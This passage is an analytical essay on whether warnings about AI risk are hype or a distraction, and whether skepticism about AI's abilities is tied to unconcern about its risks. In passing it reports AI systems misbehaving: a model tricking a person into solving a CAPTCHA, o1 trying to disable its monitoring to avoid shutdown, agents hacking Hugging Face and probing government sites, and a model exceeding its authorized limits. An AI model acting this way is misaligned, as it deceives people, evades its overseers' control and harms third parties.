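Bender and Alex Hanna, a sociologist and DAIR's director of research, gave the fullest version of this argument in *The AI Con* (2025). They open with a US Senate forum in late 2023 where Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, asked everyone for their "p(doom)," the probability they gave to an AI catastrophe. The answers ranged from 0 to 90%. Bender and Hanna call this language "a ruse" that keeps people in awe of the technology and too distracted to see the harm it does every day. One of their examples is Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested in front of his two young daughters because a facial recognition system had wrongly matched his driver's license photo to footage of a theft.

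In a KQED interview, Bender and Hanna explained why they consider AI "boosters" and "doomers" two sides of the same coin. According to netwars' summary of their book, *The AI Con* (2025), boosters imagine a world run by a benign superintelligence, doomers imagine a fully automated hellscape, and both ignore what is happening to people now.

James O'Sullivan, who studies technology and culture at University College Cork, made the argument mainly about motives in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (December 2025). He called the prophecy of superintelligence "a strategy for power." In his account, executives who say their technology could destroy the world are presenting themselves as the only people responsible enough to build it. They can then ask for enormous investment and very little regulation.

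It is harder to prove that the warnings are a deliberate strategy than to prove the carelessness Vinsel complained about, but the hype argument doesn't require a strategy. Warnings could help AI companies even if everyone who gives them is sincere.

### How much power a warning assumes

The first premise is true of warnings about superintelligence, but not of Marcus's warnings about mediocre AI or warnings about errors like the one that led to Williams's arrest. Bender and Hanna could accept this, since they want people to hear more about such errors.

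Even a warning about superintelligence doesn't necessarily promote a current product, since it may concern a machine that nobody will build for decades. Bender and Hanna define hype as aggrandizing something that "you, the consumer, absolutely need to buy or invest in" early. A person who says that nobody should build superintelligence is not urging anyone to buy it or invest in it.

The premise is strongest when a company warns about its own current model, because the warning then includes a claim about what the product can do. Marcus's case for worrying about mediocre AI mentioned OpenAI's report that one of its models had tricked a person into solving a CAPTCHA. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), OpenAI's account in GPT-4's system card, a document describing the model's training and failures, left out the prompts and interventions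 that people had supplied. The historian Yuval Noah Harari repeated a nearly identical version. OpenAI had published the document voluntarily, and Quanta Magazine suggests that such stories are better than any advertising a company could buy. This is a clear case of criti-hype, and Marcus missed it, although he is usually quick to notice hype.

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it wouldn't make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because the model's capabilities had increased so much. *The AI Mythos* (Naureckas, 2026) quotes Brian Phillips of *The Ringer*, who wrote that the industry had previously called products too dangerous to release. *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (Tech Policy Lab, 2026) quotes Bender telling the BBC that such warnings were part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power."

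Two months after she said this, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face itself disclosed the attack, and METR investigated it, so the evidence that leading models can carry out serious hacks no longer comes only from the companies selling them. The agents weren't Anthropic's, and the attack doesn't confirm everything Anthropic had said about Mythos. Critics can still fairly ask the companies to publish the evidence for each new claim.

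The argument depends heavily on AI skepticism. If the models are as weak as Bender thinks, warnings about their power exceed the evidence and count as hype. If they are stronger than that, the warnings may be accurate, and it doesn't matter that boosters also call the models powerful.

### Who benefits from the warnings

Swoboda and colleagues point out that tobacco and energy companies have usually played down the dangers of their products. One would expect AI companies to do the same, unless danger helps to sell AI. Danger could sometimes help, because a dangerous ability is often also a useful one. A model that can find security holes for a criminal can also find them for a bank, whereas causing cancer doesn't make a cigarette more useful. In *No, Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI development*, Marcus imagines an AI company announcing that it may be about to destroy humanity and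 its investors replying that they want a share of the business.

Some warnings about AI describe dangers that wouldn't attract customers. A company that admits it can't reliably control its agents is admitting to a defect in its product. A bank would pay for an agent that is good at finding security holes, but it wouldn't pay extra for one that might ignore its instructions and attack another company.

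An article from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute compares the industry's warnings to "fear, uncertainty and doubt", a sales tactic from the 1970s, and says the warnings help keep regulators away. The comparison isn't very close, because the phrase originally described IBM salespeople who frightened customers away from a rival's computers, while AI companies are warning about their own products.

A claim can be true even if someone benefits from it. A roofer who says your roof is about to leak stands to make money from the repair, which is a good reason to get a second opinion, but the second roofer still has to inspect the roof to find out whether the first was right.

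This suspicion should apply to everyone. Andreessen invests in AI and says the danger is tiny. Swoboda and colleagues report that Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said AI's current problems deserve our full attention. A company that sells AI might well prefer questions about biased pictures to a debate about whether to ban its next model. If profiting from a belief discredits it, the denial of catastrophic risk and the distraction argument also lose credibility when they come from AI companies and their investors.

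Many people who warn about AI don't work for AI companies. Hinton left Google mainly so that he could criticize it freely. Wiener published his warning in 1960, 55 years before OpenAI existed. O'Sullivan himself traces the idea of superintelligence to Good and to the mathematician John von Neumann in the 1950s and 1960s. These facts are hard to reconcile with his claim that the narrative emerged among powerful people and serves the companies' strategy, unless the companies adopted an idea that others had developed for their own reasons.

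O'Sullivan thinks the idea of superintelligence became influential because wealthy supporters of effective altruism paid for research on it and encouraged people who shared their priorities to take government jobs. That may help to explain why politicians hear more about superintelligence than about warehouse workers fired for falling behind a pace set by an algorithm. It would explain the idea's popularity, but a well-funded idea can still be right. O'Sullivan partly accepts this, since he says that work on superintelligence clarified real questions about control and long-term risk.

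### What caution cost the companies in 2026

If companies warned about AI only to attract investors, they would probably talk about danger without giving anything up. Marcus thought Anthropic was doing this in June 2026, when it wrote about having the option of a pause. He said Anthropic wanted people to discuss an option it would probably never take, and called this "cost-free" rhetoric, timed for the company's sale of shares.

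The companies did give some things up later that year. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and stopped its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. In September, OpenAI again paused training its latest models, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026).

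A few days later, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what OpenAI authorized it to do.

This is evidence that OpenAI took at least some dangers seriously. If it had only wanted to advertise GPT-6.1 Astra's power, it could have called the model frightening and sold it anyway.

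Skeptics interpret the same months differently. In September, Dario Amodei called for AI companies to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* points out that none of the companies named a model it would delay under the plan, and that Anthropic and OpenAI had both released major models that month. The companies control their own release dates, so they could have waited without anyone's permission. OpenAI did shelve a model soon afterwards, but because of its test results rather than Amodei's plan.

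The Ukrainian report *Звідусіль лунають заклики сповільнити розвиток ШІ, але наскільки це можливо*, from 24 Канал, describes several other suspicions. Some investors accused Anthropic of wanting regulations that would protect its leading position. One entrepreneur saw Amodei's essay as a way to promote the share sale. Others pointed out that AI companies could face enormous legal liability if their models caused a major cyberattack.

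Competition is another reason for doubt. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* compares AI companies to Boeing, which hid the limitations of the 737 Max while trying to catch up with Airbus. Companies under that much pressure may abandon their good intentions, so a pause of a few weeks is weak evidence of what they'll do when a rival is ahead.

The point about liability is probably the best of these. A carmaker that delays a model with bad brakes may only be avoiding lawsuits, and OpenAI could have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for the same reason, whether or not its executives fear human extinction. But a company can be sued only for harm that actually happens, so this explanation assumes that the danger is real, which contradicts the claim that the company invented it as marketing.

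The pauses are also weak evidence about larger dangers. Executives can sincerely believe in a threat that doesn't exist, and OpenAI's tests found an agent that exceeded its authority, not one that could take over the world. A training pause also doesn't stop a company from selling its existing models, so the company gives up less than it may seem to.

### The distraction argument

People can accept the third premise without thinking that the warnings are marketing. *Nature*'s editors did so in June 2023. In a passage that *Big bang, low bar* quotes, they wrote that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive." Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed the argument from articles like this one:

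1. Talk about existential risk has four effects:
   - Hype about AI and investment in it increase.
   - Technology executives dominate debates about policy, and argue for regulating themselves.
   - AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
   - Politicians concentrate on laws about future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts people from the harms AI does today.
3. So it distracts people from those harms.

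Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect has occurred, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI did grow, to $25.2 billion in a year, nearly eight times the 2022 figure. But they think the simplest explanation is ChatGPT, which both attracted investors and worried people. They make a similar point about executives, who influence policy in many industries without talk of extinction.

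Their evidence about politicians is weaker. They mention that Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes but vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models. One governor's choices don't establish a trend. They also cite President Biden's executive order on AI, which covered bias, fraud and job losses. O'Sullivan cites the same order as evidence for the other side. He accepts that it mentioned civil rights and labor, but says its strongest obligations applied to very large models and future systems.

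Both descriptions could be correct, because a government can mention every present harm in a document and still put most of its effort into hypothetical ones. To show neglect, O'Sullivan would need evidence that officials would otherwise have done more about present harms. Counting the topics in a document won't show this, and a strict rule for large models wouldn't show it on its own.

Some legislators have agreed with this complaint. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a UK House of Lords committee said fears that AI threatens human existence were exaggerated and mustn't distract policymakers from more immediate problems, though the committee didn't rule out a catastrophe.

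The second premise assumes that attention to one kind of harm takes attention away from another. Swoboda and colleagues reply that it needn't, and that worrying about existential risk may lead people to consider a wide range of dangers. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that harms from existing systems can make other existential risks worse. For example, if AI-generated misinformation made people less willing to trust health advice, it could make a severe pandemic deadlier. Someone trying to prevent extinction would then have a reason to work on misinformation now.

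Swoboda and colleagues acknowledge some real trade-offs. For instance, removing biased material from training data might help with discrimination but do nothing about existential risk. They still find the distraction argument largely unsupported. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. That is a good reason to check their examples carefully.

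### An experiment with headlines

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings distract individual readers. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. They recruited everyone through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and balanced the samples by gender and ideology.

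Each experiment had four groups. One read five headlines with short introductions about existential risk, another read about immediate harms, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. Not every experiment included all three ratings.

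The existential headlines did make people think AI more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If those headlines had distracted people, ratings of immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, should have fallen. Compared with the control group, they changed like this:

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
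|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The p-value is the probability of a change at least that large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because they tested many hypotheses, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. Only the value in the first row is below 0.05, and in that row the existential headlines made people more worried about immediate harms.

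The fall in impact is the only result that fits the distraction argument, and it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. On its own, this result would have been a reason for concern, but the third experiment was larger and found a small change in the other direction. People also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and thought the immediate harms more likely, whichever headlines they had read.

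Reading a few headlines about extinction probably doesn't make people much less concerned about present harms. Participants saw only five headlines and gave their ratings in the same survey, so reading about extinction for years might have a different effect.

The experiments are much less informative about institutions. A participant could give every harm a ten, because worrying about one didn't require worrying less about another. But a newspaper has only one front page, a legislature has time for only so many bills, and a foundation that spends a million dollars on existential risk can't also spend it on wrongful arrests. Hoes and Gilardi didn't study lawmakers, funding or editors' decisions.

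*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) draws the same distinction. It treats the experiments as evidence against a simple theory about individuals and leaves open how warnings affect funding and regulators. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make well-documented harms less visible.

### What survives of the argument

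Critics are right that a company's warning about its own product deserves as much scrutiny as its advertising, because both may exaggerate the same ability. Journalists should check the claims in a system card as they would check a sales claim. Asking what people had done to help the model would have been enough to show that the CAPTCHA story exaggerated its ability.

The argument doesn't show that people who worry about a catastrophe are promoters. A reader who thinks AI could become very powerful has no reason to accept that doomers and boosters are making the same mistake, and even an AI skeptic needn't accept it. Marcus, for example, mocks Anthropic's warnings as sales talk but gives many warnings of his own.

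It is still an open question whether the warnings have taken money and political effort away from work on present harms. Researchers could start by checking whether foundations that fund both kinds of work gave less for research on discrimination or working conditions when they gave more for existential risk. Researchers would also need to find out why, since a foundation might have cut those grants for another reason.

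## How public debate merges the two positions

Critics who call warnings about AI hype assume that anyone who fears AI must be impressed by it. The reverse mistake is also common. People learn that AI is further off, weaker or less profitable than promised, and conclude that it is less dangerous. Or they hear someone doubt AI's abilities and assume that the speaker isn't worried about its risks.

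### A survey about dates and a headline about danger

In September 2016, Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, wrote an article in *MIT Technology Review* about a survey of AI researchers. His main target in the article, headlined "No, Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity," was Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.

AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* records what the researchers had answered. In March, AAAI had sent 193 of its fellows a single question on Etzioni's behalf. It gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when "we will achieve" it. Eighty fellows (41%) replied:

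| Answer | Share | Number of fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Nobody had asked the fellows about danger. Etzioni got from their answers to his conclusion by describing 25 years as "beyond the foreseeable horizon." His argument therefore needs the extra premise that something more than 25 years away is no threat to humanity.

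Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell rejected this premise in their reply. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" in the survey, so Etzioni had counted the answer of someone worried about superintelligence as evidence that experts were not worried. Bostrom would probably have given the same answer, since he thought even the experts he had surveyed put too little weight on late dates. Dafoe and Russell also pointed out that by Etzioni's logic we should ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change.

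They also noted that Bostrom had asked experts about danger, as Etzioni's headline implied Etzioni had done. Bostrom surveyed the 100 most cited AI researchers, and more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be "on balance bad" or "extremely bad." This is better evidence about what experts feared, but it doesn't show that half of them feared extinction, because a researcher who expected high unemployment and nothing worse could have chosen "on balance bad."

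Etzioni could fairly say that the 20 fellows who answered "never" saw no threat from superintelligence, since one that never exists can't hurt anyone, though they might have worried about weaker AI. Dafoe and Russell answered people like them with the example of Lord Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day. In September 1933 he called the idea of getting energy from atoms "moonshine," and less than 24 hours later Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The example shows that a great expert can be wrong about "never." But Dafoe and Russell chose it because Rutherford was wrong, and experts have also dismissed many things that never happened.

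Etzioni responded in November. He apologized for quoting an anonymous AAAI fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He agreed that people should use data to assess claims about risk and that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He said that they still differed on many details, but he didn't defend using predictions of when superintelligence will arrive to judge whether it is dangerous.

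His complaint about the media had some basis. In its article on the survey, BioEdge asked whether readers would live long enough for a superintelligence to enslave them, and said Bostrom often made headlines by predicting they might. The same article quotes Bostrom as saying, "We have little idea when the detonation will occur." Etzioni's survey is decent evidence against the view that superintelligence was imminent, but Bostrom had not claimed that.

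Etzioni may have had better reasons for being calm than his survey, which would have given the same result even if all 54 fellows in the largest group had expected a catastrophe in 2045. Podchaser lists a later interview in which a podcast host invited him to make the case for skepticism about catastrophic AI risk.

### Newton's two camps

Casey Newton made a different mistake in *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*, the essay that Riley answered with his list of skeptics. Writing in Platformer in December 2024, Newton said a conference in Berkeley had left him struck by the gap between "external" critics, who write about AI on social networks and in newsletters, and "internal" critics, who build or study it. He associated external critics with the view that AI "is fake and sucks," and internal critics with the view that it "is real and dangerous."

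By "AI," Newton meant generative AI, especially LLMs. By "real," he meant that it was a genuine innovation that would probably support a large and profitable industry. His argument went roughly like this:

1. Generative AI is real. ChatGPT had 300 million weekly users, and technology companies planned to spend a quarter of a trillion dollars on infrastructure for AI in the following year.
2. It keeps improving. GPT-4 could handle all the prompts with which Marcus had embarrassed GPT-2 and GPT-3.
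3. As it becomes more capable and more widespread, it can do more harm.
4. People who expect the bubble to pop and AI to disappear will not prepare for that harm.
5. So their skepticism gives them a false sense of comfort.

As evidence of harm, he cited Amazon's security chief, who said attempted attacks on the company had risen from about 100 million to 750 million a day in six or seven months. AI may not have caused all of that increase. He also cited OpenAI's tests of its o1 model. When the test scenario indicated that the model was being monitored and would be shut down for pursuing its goal, it tried to disable the monitoring 5% of the time.

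The fourth step is the best part of the essay. Doubt about AI does make someone less concerned if they think LLMs will soon fade as NFTs did, because they have little reason to plan for what criminals might do with LLMs in 2030.

But near the end, Newton wrote that both crowds "agree that AI could go really, really badly." If so, the skeptics aren't very comfortable, and the two camps disagree mainly about what AI can do. His labels make this hard to see because only one of them refers to danger. Neither label fits people who think AI is both badly overrated and dangerous, as several of the people who replied to him do.

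In *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, the AI skeptic Gary Marcus agreed with Newton that people should prepare now for more dangerous AI. He wrote that he would bet a lot on diminishing returns from LLMs, but not "the entire species." He argued that even a 5% chance that he was wrong justified moving immediately, since a global treaty might take a decade to negotiate.

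Marcus then returned to his point about mediocre AI and accused Newton of thinking that a stupid AI can't be dangerous. It could be dangerous if, for example, an army chose targets with a model that hallucinates. He also said Newton had wrongly attributed to him the view that superintelligence might never arrive and LLMs would soon vanish. Marcus expects AGI to come, though not soon, and LLMs to survive as one tool among many.

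Marcus was right about the labels and about his own views. Newton had partly conceded the second point when he wrote that Marcus "doesn't say that AI is fake and sucks, exactly," only that his arguments help people who do. But Newton never claimed that weak AI is harmless, and his remark about both crowds suggests he didn't think it was. In a second reply, Marcus called Newton's worry about superintelligence legitimate and added that any defense against it has to start with a realistic estimate of how much time we have. People who fear superintelligence therefore have a reason to want good AI skeptics.

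Another skeptic, the George Washington University professor David Karpf, argues in *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate* that generative AI is dangerous specifically because it doesn't work as advertised. He says new technologies fail in two ways. Some work as intended, but on a scale that has unexpected results. Others spread into important institutions before anyone has fixed their flaws.

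Critics of ShotSpotter, a system that uses microphones to detect gunfire for the police, have objected both to its intrusion on privacy and to its errors. In 2012, *The New York Times* reported worries that the sensors also recorded people's arguments in the street. In 2024, the newspaper reported that an audit had found the system was wasting officers' time in New York. Karpf adds that the errors led police to harass Black people and to try to jail some of them.

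A better detector would help with the second complaint but not the first, since it might pick up even more of what people say in the street. So "AI is dangerous" can be an objection to a product that works or to one that doesn't, and improving the product may reduce the danger or increase it. Newton's essay is mostly about the danger from products that work. Karpf conceded Newton's main complaint about skeptics, that they had been slow to admit how much the models had improved.

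The journalist Edward Ongweso Jr. subtitled his reply "On Casey Newton and the shallowness of anti-skepticism." In the extracts reproduced in *The phony comforts of the AI industry's useful idiots* (aramzsxyz, 2024), his main complaints are that Newton's framework leaves out finances, harms and political economy, and that it would probably overlook deepfakes, propaganda and assassination drones as long as hundreds of millions of people were using chatbots.

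The complaint about finances is a good one, because Newton's own definition of "real" included profit, and a count of weekly users doesn't show whether a company makes money from them. The other complaint is unfair to Newton, who had just written about attacks on infrastructure and had also reported on deepfakes.

A person can think superintelligence is a fantasy and still be seriously concerned about AI. Unlike Marcus, Paris Marx regards AGI as little more than a science fiction dream, but still sees AI as dangerous, partly because it can shift authority from individuals to centralized institutions. In Disconnect's *Dismissing critics has “real and dangerous” consequences*, Marx wrote that AI "can both suck and be dangerous," depending on the use.

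Marx also reminded readers that Newton had come to regret keeping an open mind about cryptocurrency. That is a reason to check Newton's evidence carefully, but it does little to show whether AI will follow the same course as crypto. Progress in 2025 and 2026 has since supported Newton's claim that AI would keep improving. That progress doesn't affect his critics' objection to the two camps, which never depended on how good AI was.

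The word "fake" also caused confusion. Max Read discussed the essay in his newsletter a few months later and found it hard to tell whom Newton and others like him were answering. He suspected that they were mainly responding to a dismissive mood on social media. One of his readers, a technology worker and self-described Luddite, commented that by "fake" they meant the industry's finances, and that the technology itself was obviously real and sometimes useful. Newton and this reader would have disagreed about little except whether AI companies could make money.

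People on both sides also felt unwelcome. Read quotes Kevin Roose, Newton's podcast co-host, saying he faced a "social penalty for taking AGI progress seriously." In Tech Policy Press' *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, an artist who works with AI's glitches reports that people who raise doubts about AI's abilities in policy meetings apologize for sounding like skeptics. If admitting a doubt or a worry gets people assigned to the other side, they have a reason to keep it to themselves, and each camp will look more uniform than it is.

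### What GPT-5's launch could not refute

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Roytburg (2025) reports in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch* that users disliked the model's colder personality so much that OpenAI had to bring back GPT-4o. Many people concluded from the troubled launch that AI was reaching its limits, although a chatbot's personality is poor evidence of that.

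Within days, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, declared that "Doomer narratives were wrong." Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduces his post. He praised the progress AI companies were making and didn't call GPT-5 a disappointment. Doomers, he wrote, had predicted a "rapid take-off," in which the leading model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and soon become a godlike superintelligence. Instead, he argued, companies were competing closely, with models that had similar scores and kept overtaking one another. He also called predictions of enormous job losses overhyped, because models still needed people to set their goals, prompt them and check their work.

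"Doomer narratives" covers several predictions, and his evidence bears on them very differently:

| Prediction | What his evidence showed in August 2025 |
|---|---|
| A self-improving model will leave its rivals behind | It hadn't happened yet |
| AI will put huge numbers of people out of work | The models of that time needed a lot of human help |
| People will lose control of very capable AI | Nothing |
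| Criminals or terrorists will use AI to do great harm | Nothing |
| AI will concentrate power in a few hands | Competition was limiting the power of any one company |

Sacks was right that the pattern he described, in which rivals keep overtaking one another, is inconsistent with a take-off that has already begun. That counts against anyone who expected one by the summer of 2025. But a prediction about 2027 or 2035 can't be proven wrong in 2025, and Sacks himself said that the situation "could change." Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) was more careful than the opening line of his post, and took the post's main lesson to be that dominance by one model now looked far-fetched.

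People could also lose control of AI without a take-off. If five companies each built an AI that people couldn't correct, competition wouldn't make any of them safe, and each company might hesitate to slow down for fear of falling behind. Competition could make misuse worse as well. Sacks welcomed open-source models that offer 80% to 90% of the capability for 10% to 20% of the cost, but they offer criminals the same capability at the same low cost.

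By the definition used here, Sacks was also concerned about at least one AI risk, though he was an AI risk skeptic about take-off and job losses. He thought the most likely bad outcome was an alliance of corporations and the state that used AI for censorship and control, and he liked competition partly because it made that harder.

Fortune (2025) presented the post as reassurance about the economy. Tyler Cowen, the economist who reproduced it on Marginal Revolution, agreed with Sacks even though he was pleased with GPT-5. He thought its release was evidence against both the destructive and the utopian extremes. His example shows that people could doubt the doomers without being disappointed by GPT-5. It was also possible to be disappointed by the model and still fear AI.

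*GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences*, published in Transformer, replied that progress hadn't slowed at all. It argued that GPT-5 wasn't much bigger than its predecessors, so nobody should have expected a leap, and that its result fitted METR's trend exactly. OpenAI had simply given an impressive name to a modest update. The article warned that policymakers such as Sacks would now have a "false sense of security." *GPT-5 The Reverse DeepSeek Moment* similarly complained about the impression the launch would leave in Washington.

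Transformer's account of the GPT-5 launch is convincing, but it addresses only part of the problem. If readers conclude that AI is safe when progress slows and dangerous when it speeds up, the next disappointing product will reassure them again. Transformer could have added that most of the dangers on the list didn't depend on GPT-5.

*Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress* quotes a broader conclusion from Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, who said that the notion of imminent AGI had been harmful and was "now effectively proven wrong." The article objects that people who say this often mean only that AGI won't arrive in the next year or two, but then make policy as if it were decades away. Etzioni did something similar with a much longer period, 25 years. Even if Krishnan was right about the next two years, governments planning a decade ahead would also need to know about the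 eight after that.

Sacks's evidence about competition has held up well. In late 2026, OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models were still level on Epoch's index. But in July of that year, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face even though there had been no take-off and no model was dominant.

Useful AI products can reassure people about AI risk as effectively as disappointing ones. In an introduction published four months before the attack, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) described how people had moved on from the fear of extinction once they were using AI for work, school and their children's birthday parties. Someone who plans a party with a chatbot learns a fair amount about how useful it is, but almost nothing about whether anyone could control a much more capable successor.

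### When doubt serves an interest

Sacks's job was to promote American AI, which raises the question of whether he doubted the dangers because the evidence was weak or because doubt was useful. In *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool*, Seth Baum (2018) distinguishes intellectual skepticism, which aims at a better understanding of the subject, from politicized skepticism, which people express in public to achieve something else, though one statement can have both aims.

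Baum's main model is the tobacco industry. From the 1950s, when scientists were linking smoking to cancer, cigarette companies argued that the science was unresolved and that governments therefore shouldn't regulate. They were trying to persuade officials and the public, not scientists. Fossil fuel companies later did much the same with global warming. Field also compares AI risk skepticism with doubts about climate science that delayed policy.

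Baum uses "superintelligence skepticism" for both the belief that nobody will build superintelligence (AI skepticism) and the belief that it wouldn't be very dangerous (AI risk skepticism). He expected different people to have an interest in each. A company that sells AI would mostly want to cast doubt on the danger, because it needs customers to believe in the product. Academics had more reason to doubt that superintelligence was possible. Unfulfilled promises had cost the field funding before, as after the Lighthill report, so some researchers might want to avoid grand predictions.

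In "Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool", Seth Baum acknowledged that he had little evidence of skepticism being used politically. He found no advertising campaigns and few personal attacks, and he treated Oren Etzioni's article, which included a comparison to Donald Trump and was followed by an apology, as the exception. He suspected that some corporate leaders and public intellectuals were using skepticism for political ends, but he didn't claim to have documented their motives. A survey he cited had found that only two of 45 AGI projects dismissed the risks. Most of the paper is about what might happen in the future.

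The comparison with tobacco has a more basic weakness. Cigarette companies disputed a link that scientists could study in people who had already smoked for decades. Harm from a superintelligence can't be studied that way, so a company that calls the danger uncertain may be right. Baum accepts that the skeptics could be correct and that regulation could do more harm than good. On global warming, historians could point to a mismatch between ExxonMobil's publicity and what its own scientists had confirmed. Similarly strong evidence about an AI company might be, for example, an internal report that found a serious danger the company was denying in public.

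The cases from 2025 and 2026 don't include anything like that. The closest fit with Baum's idea is a warning from Sacks, reported by Fortune (2026) in January, that pessimism could make America lose the AI race. Fortune also reported that he equated calls for better safety infrastructure with abandoning the race. His warning gives people a reason to stop being pessimistic, but no reason to think the pessimists are wrong.

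Sacks could defend the argument as a claim about priorities. If China would build the same systems with fewer safeguards, falling behind might be more dangerous than racing. That would be a serious argument, but he would have to compare the two dangers, and he couldn't do that while dismissing concern about one of them as a bad attitude.

Sacks was an investor as well as an official, so it was easy to suspect his motives. Newton and Marcus, who agreed about little else in December 2024, both said they didn't want him regulating AI, and *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress* accuses him of repeating Nvidia's talking points. But Sacks may have agreed with Nvidia because he had thought about the question and reached the same conclusion. Krishnan's remark is even harder to classify. He called the belief in imminent AGI both "harmful", which concerns its effects, and "proven wrong", which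 concerns its truth, and he may have meant both sincerely.

Transformer did report one undisclosed interest that month. Aaron Ginn had criticized export controls in *The Wall Street Journal* without mentioning that his company was a partner of Nvidia. Readers should have known this, but criticizing export controls doesn't necessarily mean claiming that AI is weak or safe, so his criticism isn't a clear case of what Baum predicted.

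Politics can also discourage doubt, as the apologetic skeptics in policy meetings show. If people who think AI is weak have to apologize for saying so, officials may plan for machines that don't exist and neglect the faults of current systems. Baum was mainly worried about powerful groups spreading doubt they didn't need to justify, but a committee can be misled just as badly when its members are afraid to raise doubts.

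### Questions that separate the positions

It is usually easier to find out what someone believes than why they say it. Four questions do most of the work:

1. What do you expect AI to be able to do, and by when?
2. What harm do you expect, and how capable would AI have to be to cause it?
3. If an organization you trusted built the same system, would your view change?
4. If AI turned out to be much more capable than you expect, would you worry more, less or about the same?

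The first question is about AI skepticism, the second about concern, and the third about distrust. The fourth shows how a person's beliefs are connected. Someone who is calm only because she thinks AI is weak should answer "more." Someone who worries mainly about faulty gunshot detectors might answer "less." Andreessen, who thinks AI is already as smart as a person and isn't afraid of it, would presumably answer "about the same."

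The title of Tech Policy Press' *What Happens When Superintelligence Doesn't Appear in a Few Months* expresses only a very mild doubt, though a reader who saw nothing else would probably file the article under AI skepticism. Even the *AI 2027* forecasters put strong AGI years away when they gave their dates in November 2025. The article's complaint about "misdirected AI investments" is a better sign of AI skepticism, since it suggests the money is buying less than its backers expect.

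On the second question, the writer is concerned. The article lists worse health, fewer jobs, damage to critical thinking and creativity, and life-or-death decisions in defense and criminal justice that people hand to a machine and can't explain. None of these requires superintelligence. The writer also shows some distrust, suggesting that the consequences might be acceptable to people who think freedom and democracy are incompatible. A trustworthy developer might therefore ease some of the worry, but people still couldn't explain the machine's decisions.

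The fourth question has no single answer here. More capable AI might improve people's health but replace more of them at work. It might also make fewer mistakes about who should go to prison, but a defendant would still want to know the reasons for the decision.
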